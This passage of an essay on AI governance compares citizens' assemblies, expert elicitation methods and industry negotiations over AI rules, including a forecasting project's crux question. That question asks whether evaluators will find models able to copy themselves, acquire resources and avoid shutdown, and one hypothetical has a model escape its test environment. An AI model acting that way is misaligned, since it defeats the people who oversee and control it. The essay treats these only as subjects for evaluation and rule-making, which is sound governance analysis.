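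No public authority asked for the proposals, so none has to respond to them. The EPFL AI Center calls them "a working basis" for further academic and political debate.

### Snohomish County: 80% or nothing

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has about 870,000 people. Its assembly, held in May and June 2026, considered the narrower question of how the county government itself should use AI. Local reporters had found that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, the county council passed a resolution supporting the assembly and agreed to formally receive its recommendations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that the council had also agreed to respond to them.

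The organisers, a non-profit called Civic Genius, sent 15,000 letters, selected 40 residents and offered them $500 each. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40 as the number who deliberated, but Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final stage. Losing more than a quarter of the sample matters in a group this small, particularly if those who stayed away cared less about AI or trusted the county less.

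Members disagreed strongly at the start. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) quotes one who was "very against AI" and describes others who feared that the county would fall behind without it. Members wrote draft recommendations, posted them on the walls for others to comment on, and voted anonymously on their phones. A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 passed.

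The only recommendation everybody supported is among the vaguest. It would have the county use AI only if, after weighing several considerations, "the tool is the best solution". A department that wants to buy a system will nearly always think it is. Under another recommendation, which more than 95% supported, the county would "consider the current and future budget implications".

But other recommendations with the same level of support are good rules. The county should tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, in plain words or with "an obvious banner". Where an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee must "manually verify the outcome and provide an avenue for appeal". An official could follow either rule, and a resident could tell if the official hadn't. The recommendation on audits falls in between. It ties their frequency to each system's risk and lists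 what they should measure, but it doesn't set a standard that a system must meet. During discussions, a group of members had proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%.

The best-documented rejected proposal was that the county should use AI to help employees and not to replace "an entire department or position class". It received 79% support. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it. So six people could block a recommendation, which makes the rule much closer to consensus than to majority voting.

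Such a high threshold favours uncontroversial rules. Under it, the Irish assembly would still have rejected the existing clause, which 87% voted against, but it could not have told parliament what to do instead, because only 64% supported abortion without a stated reason. The argument for a high threshold is that a council will find it harder to ignore 80% of a representative group than 55%. That may be true, but Font and colleagues' results suggest that such recommendations also do well because the threshold has already removed most of the contested ones.

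Snohomish softened the effect by publishing the recommendations that had failed with between 50% and 80% support. They went into the final report under the label "broad support", so the council can still read and adopt the one about jobs. Another minority wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept bringing them back to the county's own use of AI. These members wrote their own list in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to print it as an appendix. This is a better record of dissent than the Swiss one, and it is easy to copy.

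The assembly never heard from the county employees who would have to carry out its rules. The county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence, KNKX reports, although a council member had recommended sending IT staff. Speakers with a commercial interest included the head of the procurement company Civic Marketplace and a city council member who works for Dell. Civic Marketplace later supported the article by Greene Barrett that praises the process. Staff could have testified without a vote, as companies did, and might have told members which recommendations were unworkable.

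Members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, one of the two council members who sponsored the project, said the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but he would be disappointed if it just filed the recommendations away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). New America's announcement of a November discussion with both sponsors described the 35 recommendations but no policy that had come out of them. Four months is a short time for a council, so even if none has been adopted, this isn't yet a stalemate. The oversight board that members asked for will be a better test than recognition, because it would cost money and could tell departments to stop using tools they like.

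### Panels with nobody obliged to answer

Belgium held a panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (Wetherall-Grujić, 2024) reports that the organisers invited 16,200 people, heard back from more than 1,000 and selected 60, a third of them aged 16 to 24. Over three weekends, the members chose their own topics, which ranged from defence to health and the media.

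The European Parliament voted on the AI Act between the panel's first and second weekends. The members were due to present their conclusions on 25 May, four days after national governments gave the Act their final approval and about five weeks before the presidency ended. The organisers had always meant the panel to guide later policy, not to change the Act. One of them said it would be "an amazing success" if the EU took the findings into account or if another presidency held a panel.

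Britain's People's Panel on AI was smaller still. Connected by Data recruited 11 people to follow the public events around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023 and give their verdict at the end of the week. Among other things, they asked for a global body in which citizens would sit alongside experts and governments. The British government had not commissioned the panel, and the summit's negotiators did not have to wait for its verdict. One or two unusual members could also change the result in a group that small, so a panel like this can show that lay people can follow the debate, but not what the public would conclude.

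### Two juries and the value of an explanation

Two citizens' juries in England considered a much more precise question, whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain itself. Each jury had 18 people and spent five days on the question (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). The jurors compared three imaginary systems. The most accurate gave no explanation for its decisions, the least accurate explained them fully, and the third was in between. The jurors then voted separately on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should be offered rehabilitation.

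The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for the two medical uses, but valued an explanation at least as much for the other two. They reasoned, sensibly, that a patient having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly, whereas a rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time or to show that the system is biased. Professionals often assume, contrary to the jurors' view, that patients want explanations above all.

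An assembly that voted on "AI decisions should be explainable" would probably have passed it by a large majority and missed this difference. The principles in the public's constitution for Anthropic's model had the same weakness, because people approved them without seeing them applied. If a jury on political persuasion voted separately on the campaign speech, the letter to the neighbour and the 41-year-old father, it would probably produce a more useful rule than an assembly that debated "manipulation".

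The design forced the jurors to accept that accuracy and explanation conflict. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that for many important decisions, a model people can understand is about as accurate as one they can't. If she is right, the jurors were sometimes weighing a trade-off that a good engineer could have avoided.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, also had a reason to listen to the juries. It helped to commission them while it was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. In the guidance, published in 2020, the regulator and the Alan Turing Institute advised organisations to consider the setting when deciding what kind of explanation to give. The regulator had also consulted industry and might have reached this conclusion anyway, but this is the closest match between lay advice and official text among the cases on AI. The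 question was narrow, the timing was right, and the regulator gave up nothing by following the advice.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal concerns how fast companies should develop the most powerful models. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They wrote in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said the industry should slow down. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) had already argued for giving randomly chosen citizens a role in AI governance.

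Landemore and Tang argue that the companies, and the American and Chinese governments behind them, are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag, which they all want most. If one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry, so anyone who doubts the rest will go for a hare too. Here the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

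Whether to slow down depends heavily on trust, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each side, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Cooperation is harder with more players. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is only 59%. That is below the 75% threshold, so the company will race even though it would prefer a shared slowdown.

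On this account, the players need assurance about each other to slow down, but nobody needs to force them. Landemore and Tang think this assurance takes verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which would help with verification. But evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own thresholds, won't reassure a rival government, whereas an independent assembly might.

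This depends heavily on whether the game is a stag hunt. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, and a credible witness doesn't help. Landemore and Tang answer that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that believes this has reason to cooperate, but one that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still want the lead, and it isn't obvious why a panel of randomly chosen people would change its mind.

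Governments' record of adopting assemblies' proposals is discouraging too. Ireland's assembly had a parliament committed to answering it and a referendum to follow. A global assembly would have neither, and the French case suggests that even a president's public promise does not protect proposals that cost powerful industries money. Slowing AI development would be among the most costly and contested proposals an assembly could make. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but it had no formal part in the negotiations and no government had to respond.

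Landemore and Tang could fairly reply that their assembly would have a different job. The French convention needed parliament to pass laws, whereas their assembly would act as a witness and would only need the companies to believe it. If every company knows that all the others have seen the same public threshold, any company that crosses it will at least stand out. But lay members can't inspect a model. They would rely on the evaluators' findings, so a rival that distrusts the evaluators has little reason to trust the assembly. The assembly would contribute by deciding what level of risk is acceptable, a question of values that lay people are well placed to consider.

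People also disagree about who should run such a deliberation. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to hold a global one, because they could use their models to question hundreds of millions of people in the same week. This would reach far more people than an assembly, but the companies would once again choose the questions and hold the answers. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign is trying to build community assemblies and global deliberation into international AI governance, which would give an assembly a recognised audience, though not one that controls any AI company.

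Citizens' assemblies are also slow. Snohomish County took about a year from the council's resolution to the final report, even though the question concerned only the county's own offices. An assembly that started work after evaluators found something alarming would finish far too late. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly meet in advance to set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, and that assemblies may also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. For instance, a global assembly could decide beforehand how long a company must wait before training a stronger model if its current one has escaped its test environment. The companies that have already called for a slowdown could commit to following the assembly's decision before it is made.

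## Structured elicitation among experts who disagree

Landemore and Tang's global assembly would decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, but its members would need experts to tell them how large the risk is. Well-informed people's estimates of the most serious risks can differ more than a hundredfold. Organisers can use several methods to collect such judgements without letting the most senior or most talkative person decide the outcome. Some methods combine the judgements into one answer, and others are meant to find out exactly what the experts disagree about.

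### Delphi

Suppose five researchers use the Delphi method to estimate how many more percentage points of support a tailored political message gains than a general one. In the first anonymous round, they answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12. The researcher who answered 12 explains that most studies test a single message, whereas a chatbot can talk to the same voter for weeks. Everyone reads this explanation before answering again. The organiser stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the answers settle.

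Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a professor, and lets the professor back down without embarrassment. Asking for reasons also brings out facts that only one person knows, which groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to mention. But anonymity doesn't remove all pressure to conform. The researcher who answered 12 may drop to 4 just because nobody else is close, and the final figures would look the same if the others had found a real mistake. So estimates that converge aren't necessarily more accurate.

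The largest recent example on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. The experts held AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the public most vulnerable to them.

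These are averages, which can hide the disagreement a rule-maker most needs to know about. The average chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities, which include persuasion and manipulation, was 21.5%. Nearly everyone may have said about 20%, or a fifth of the experts may have said 90% and the rest about 4%. The published margin of error, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. Saeri and colleagues have released their data, so others can check how the answers were spread.

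Averaging can also remove the conditions that make advice useful. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), which is mainly about health care, warns that answers may drift towards generalised statements and lose their caveats. An expert might accept tailored political messages if the recipient asked for them and the system verified their identity. After three rounds, that answer could become "tailored messages require caution", which fails the two-reader test.

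A variant called the Policy Delphi is meant for questions with no single correct answer, and aims to map disagreement instead of reducing it. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 Policy Delphi that asked 29 experts about European AI rules. The experts largely agreed that whether the rules last will depend more on enforcement than on their technical details or scope. They also thought the most desirable policies, including more citizen participation, were among the less likely.

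Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, and 19 answered the second round. Only one of the 19 came from industry, and the agreement about enforcement might not have held with more industry participants. Seven of the 19 were new, which brought in more points of view, and the researchers didn't show participants the full first-round results. The study therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind after reading an opponent's reasons.

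### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi organisers usually give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers.

For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low figure, an equal chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The table shows where the true values fell for two imaginary experts who each answered 20 questions.

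| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Expert B is overconfident, because half of the true values fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Even if B's narrowness score were twice A's, A would still have about 2,000 times B's weight.

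This would suit the factual part of the persuasion dispute. An organiser could ask experts to predict the results of finished but unpublished trials of tailored messages, then give more weight to the most accurate experts' forecasts of what a new model is likely to do.

Testing people against known answers doesn't work for values, because nobody has a list of correct ones. Suppose everyone accepts that, without a ban on tailored messages, there is a 30% chance that someone will manipulate an election. The ban would prevent this but take away a benefit that users value at 1 unit. A person who considers manipulation five times as bad as losing the benefit supports the ban, since 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1. A person who considers it only twice as bad opposes the ban, since 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Neither has made a mistake that a test could reveal. An organiser could check whether people apply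 their values consistently, but that wouldn't rule out callous values, which can also be applied consistently.

Value judgements can also enter a study through its rating scale. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Treating these as equivalent would value a life at $100,000, while American regulators typically use a figure above $10 million. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. But an expert thinking of an expensive cyberattack and one thinking of a pandemic could both report a 15% chance of "catastrophe" and seem to agree.

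Performance weighting is also less reliable for distant events, because an expert who predicts next year well may not predict 2100 well. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to express such uncertainty. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces you can't see, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Reporting both numbers shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance, which a single figure such as 2/6 would hide.

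### American medical consensus conferences

A panel can write a joint statement instead of combining numbers. The US National Institutes of Health held conferences for this purpose from 1977 to 2013, which were the model for the Danish ones. Each panel's statement advised doctors on how to use a treatment or technology.

Kosecoff and colleagues (1987) compared hospital practice with the consensus statements' recommendations for several procedures. According to Kaluzny, in *Dissemination and Impact of Consensus Development Statements*, they found that the conferences had been moderately successful at reaching the right doctors but had largely failed to change what those doctors did. Doctors who knew about a conference on breast cancer followed its advice more often, but this reflected differences that existed before the conference. The study covered only one part of the United States, so the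 result may not hold for the whole country.

Similarly, doctors in Canada knew about new guidelines on caesarean sections, agreed with them and reported changing their practice, but hospital records showed little or no change. In Norway, by contrast, the average number of ultrasound examinations per pregnancy fell after a conference whose statement the Norwegian Health Directorate had adopted as the national guideline. Kaluzny thinks the adoption may explain more of the change than the statement itself.

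An AI company has an easier task in one respect, because it can retrain one model instead of persuading thousands of doctors. A good expert statement could therefore have a large effect if the company adopts it. But nothing in the evidence from medicine suggests that publishing a statement is enough to make a reluctant company adopt it.

Critics also complained that the American panels avoided the disputed points. A panel that has to agree within a few days can easily do this by recommending what nobody opposes and calling for more research on the rest. Researchers who classified 24 of the panels' statements found that one type was long and abstract and contained few recommendations. This fits the complaint, but Kaluzny notes that nobody had systematically studied how a statement's style affects doctors' decisions, so we don't know whether evasive wording explains why the conferences had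 so little effect. A panel can also take a clear position when its experts disagree, as the first Danish one did on breast screening.

### How expert reports on AI record dissent

The two main international reports on AI avoid some of this pressure because their experts don't have to agree on policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the scientific evidence, with input from more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback to the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. A government that opposes regulation therefore has less reason to fight over the text, but legislators have to work out what the evidence implies for a rule.

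These reports can record disagreement by describing the competing positions. The 2025 edition stated that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more honest than a compromise such as "moderate risk", but it doesn't show how many experts held each view or what would change their minds.

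The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI carries a disclaimer that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. This makes it harder for one member to delay the whole report. But readers can't tell from a general disclaimer whether every member supports a given finding or a third of them doubt it. Snohomish County's assembly gave readers more information by publishing its failed recommendations and the range of support they received. An expert panel could similarly have its members rate each finding anonymously, then publish the spread of ratings.

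### A tournament and an adversarial collaboration

Experts who disagree can also study their disagreement together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, frustrated by unproductive debates in his field, pioneered "adversarial collaboration". As *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* explains, scholars on opposite sides identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle it, jointly gather that evidence and publish the result whoever is right.

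The Forecasting Research Institute applied this idea to AI after an earlier attempt, a tournament held from June to October 2022, ended in deadlock. The institute had asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side.

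Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they would never face embarrassment for a wrong forecast about 2100. In support of this, the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried others were.

Critics of the tournament suggested that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many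 of the concerned participants.

Over eight weeks, the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic spent 80. The sceptics read background material chosen with help from Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned outside experts on AI risk. All participants debated on an online forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

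The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, the human population would stay below one million for the next million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
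| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two sides moved slightly closer, but not mainly because of each other's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and the study had no control group that followed the news without joining the debates.

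In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem either. The sceptics knew that the concerned group feared AI systems would seek power as a means to almost any goal. The concerned group knew that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult.

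Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary disagreed about what this meant. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because it was predicting something without precedent. Another replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records counts strongly against it. That reply would be more convincing if those records covered longer periods, but most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, so the superforecasters were off by ten years and the experts by five. This is a reason not to defer automatically to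 either group, though one question doesn't show who is right about extinction.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

In everyday debate, a "crux" is a point that would change someone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes in the form of questions that would resolve by 2030 and change forecasts for 2100. They considered both how much an answer would change people's forecasts and how likely that answer was, because a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen is unlikely to settle anything. The project produced about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions and more careful ones on four.

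The best question for bringing the sides together was whether an evaluation group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The calculation for one pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, shows why even this question was expected to narrow the disagreement so little.

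| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that evaluators find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances in the last row into one figure of about 22%. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. (They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%.) Finding the dangerous abilities would push this pair further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap is expected to narrow because the evaluators are more likely to find nothing, in which case Yael relaxes a little.

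Very low forecasts also limit how much people can expect to change their minds. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The forecasts run to 2100, so even after surprising news by 2030, most of that period would still be uncertain.

The two sides also trusted different people. The median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would drop from 25% to 6% if several leading alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, halved their own estimates, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Quoting an authority that only one side respects would therefore do little to help an AI company reassure both.

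The forecasts barely moved, but this alone does not show that the project failed, because other adversarial collaborations also seldom end with one side fully persuaded. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run an experiment together, which is not possible for forecasts about the year 2100.

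The project did identify fairly precisely where the two groups disagreed. Both thought very capable AI is likely this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would overtake people in everything that matters, whether it would develop goals that make killing people useful, and how well society would respond. Rule-makers can use these findings to avoid wasting time on irrelevant evidence. For example, faster US economic growth by 2030 would not have changed the typical forecast in either group.

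*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts such disputes into differences over definitions, facts, causes and morals. The forecasting project dealt mostly with facts and causes. A rule also has to settle how much present benefit people should give up to reduce a small chance of disaster, and the project left that question open.

### Can a rule rest on a test?

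The experts' shared interest in dangerous abilities suggests a conditional rule. If independent evaluators found that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the developer would have to keep it off the market until its safeguards passed a further test.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still accept such a rule if they each think the risk is large enough to justify it. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding. A sceptic with that forecast who thinks a delay is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.5% would then support one, even though the median concerned participant would still put the risk about 25 times higher. Several sceptics already considered a 1% risk high, and one wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

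The test would work less well in the other direction. If evaluators found nothing, the median concerned participant would still put the risk at about 23% and would presumably want strict controls. For that person, a rule that applies only after a positive finding is a compromise. It is attractive if the alternative is no rule, but much less so if legislators are about to pass a stricter one.

A conditional rule is also easier for sceptics to accept than an immediate limit. The median sceptic saw only a 1% chance that evaluators would find these abilities by 2030. If a delay would do 100 units of harm, that person would expect 1 unit of harm from the conditional rule and 100 from a delay that starts now. Both sides can agree to the rule because they expect different things to happen, much as two people can agree on the terms of a bet.

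Participants could still disagree once the agreement was drafted as a rule. One sceptic objected that a model might have all three abilities "only barely", or have them without ever using them to harm anyone. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would make them less worried, since it would show that evaluators were catching problems in time. So before anyone knows the result, the drafters must define how capable is too capable, choose the evaluators and decide what will follow from the result. They should also define an adequate search, because a careless evaluator could miss abilities that the model has.

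People's forecasts of their own future opinions are an unreliable basis for such a rule. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes considering what they would think if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, their median forecast of catastrophe was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, lower than their original forecast. People who agree to a rule today because they expect to find a test convincing may change their minds when they see the result.

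The same approach could work for part of the persuasion dispute. Supporters and opponents of OpenAI's ban could agree in advance on a randomised trial comparing tailored messages with general ones, and on how much more persuasive the tailored ones would have to be to justify keeping the ban. A trial might satisfy people who oppose the ban because they think tailoring has little effect, but it wouldn't satisfy those who think adults should be free to request tailored arguments however well they work.

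The forecasters also had nothing to lose if a test came out badly. A developer could lose months of sales, so while the rule is still a draft, it has a reason to argue for a higher threshold, a friendlier evaluator or a narrower definition of "avoiding shutdown".

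## Rule-writing by organised interests: capture, dilution and deadlock

Developers, governments and campaign groups have negotiated several AI norms directly. Unlike the forecasters, or the citizens in most assemblies, their delegates answered to organisations that stood to gain or lose from the outcome. In four of these negotiations, one can compare the wording of a disputed point before and after the talks and ask who changed it.

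### Europe's expert group and its red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. Many came from companies and trade associations, and most of the others from universities, consumer groups and civil-rights organisations. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The members drafted the text themselves, and nobody had a formal veto. According to a note in the finished guidelines, members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement.

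The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of only four ethicists by his own count, worked on the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he recounts that the list included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring (the state rating citizens on their behaviour) and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Ala-Pietilä gently asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and members who wanted a more positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead.

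Metzinger (2019) was already making this complaint about three weeks before publication, when he showed a European Parliament panel slides stating that no non-negotiable red lines remained and that industry dominated the guidelines. Others support parts of his account. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, attributes the removal of the phrase to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. The mathematician Häggström (2019) confirms in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that text he had prepared with Metzinger did not make it into the final version.

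Other members were less damning. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the guidelines in print. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* quotes Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group that had a seat and takes some money from technology companies. He said his organisation had criticised industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, but was not "an anti-tech lobby". Even Metzinger was ambivalent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints his view that the guidelines were a compromise he wasn't proud of, but still the best in the world. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence because they contained personal data, so outsiders couldn't check for conflicts of interest.

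This comes close to capture. The wording changed in industry's favour, and two members blame industry's presence in the group, but no record of the arguments is available. A member could reasonably have argued that bans belong in law rather than in voluntary guidelines. The group's next document gives that argument some support, because in June 2019 the same members recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals.

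When the Commission published a White Paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and another member of the group, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. But the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, restored one of the three red lines that Metzinger names.

| Red line | Guidelines of 2019 | AI Act |
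|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A "critical concern" | Banned, for companies as well as governments |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | A "critical concern" | Outside the Act, which exempts military systems |
| AI that people can't understand or control | No red line | No ban, but safety duties for the most capable models |

The Act also bans some practices that Metzinger's three examples don't cover, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. The expert group deserves little credit for these bans. An elected parliament and national governments wrote them under majority voting, after years of campaigning by groups such as Access Now. However, the case shows that a point delegates remove from a voluntary text can return in a law.

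### Facial recognition without consent

In December 2013 the US government announced talks on a voluntary code for companies that use facial recognition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, began the meetings in February 2014 and let anyone attend. Trade associations, companies and privacy groups drafted the code themselves and had to reach consensus on it, since the agency did not put it to a vote.

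The main dispute was whether companies should need people's consent before identifying them by their faces, as privacy groups wanted. The privacy advocates' main reason, according to the joint statement published by the digital-rights group EFF (2015), was that people can change a stolen password but not a face. The advocates eventually asked industry participants to agree that people should be able to walk down a public street without companies they have never heard of tracking them and identifying them by name. According to Common Dreams (2015), they could not get agreement "even with that basic, specific premise". The law firm Mintz (2015) also reports that industry participants couldn't agree on any concrete situation in which a company should have to get consent first.

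On 16 June 2015, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out of the US government's talks on facial recognition after 16 months. The law firm Hunton's list of the nine includes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Center for Democracy & Technology and Consumer Watchdog. Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* reports that they wanted the government to reconsider this way of making rules. The Center for Digital Democracy, one of the nine, had never liked it, and its *Privacy and Consumer Advocates Leave Administration’s “Multistakeholder” Negotiations on Facial Recognition* criticises the talks for relying on the data industry to support limits on itself.

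The trade association NetChoice gave a different account in AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015), saying that everybody wanted people to feel confident about their privacy. It thought the participants could still agree on transparency, notice, data security and some control over whether a company shares facial data with outsiders.

In June 2016 the remaining participants finished a set of "best practice recommendations" that closely match NetChoice's list. They encourage companies to tell people about facial recognition, protect the data and let people control its sharing with unaffiliated companies. They include no recommendation to obtain consent before identifying someone. In deciding how to handle the data, a company should "consider" factors such as consumers' reasonable expectations. A shop that scans every customer's face could consider these and carry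 on scanning, and two readers would struggle to agree on whether it had broken the rule.

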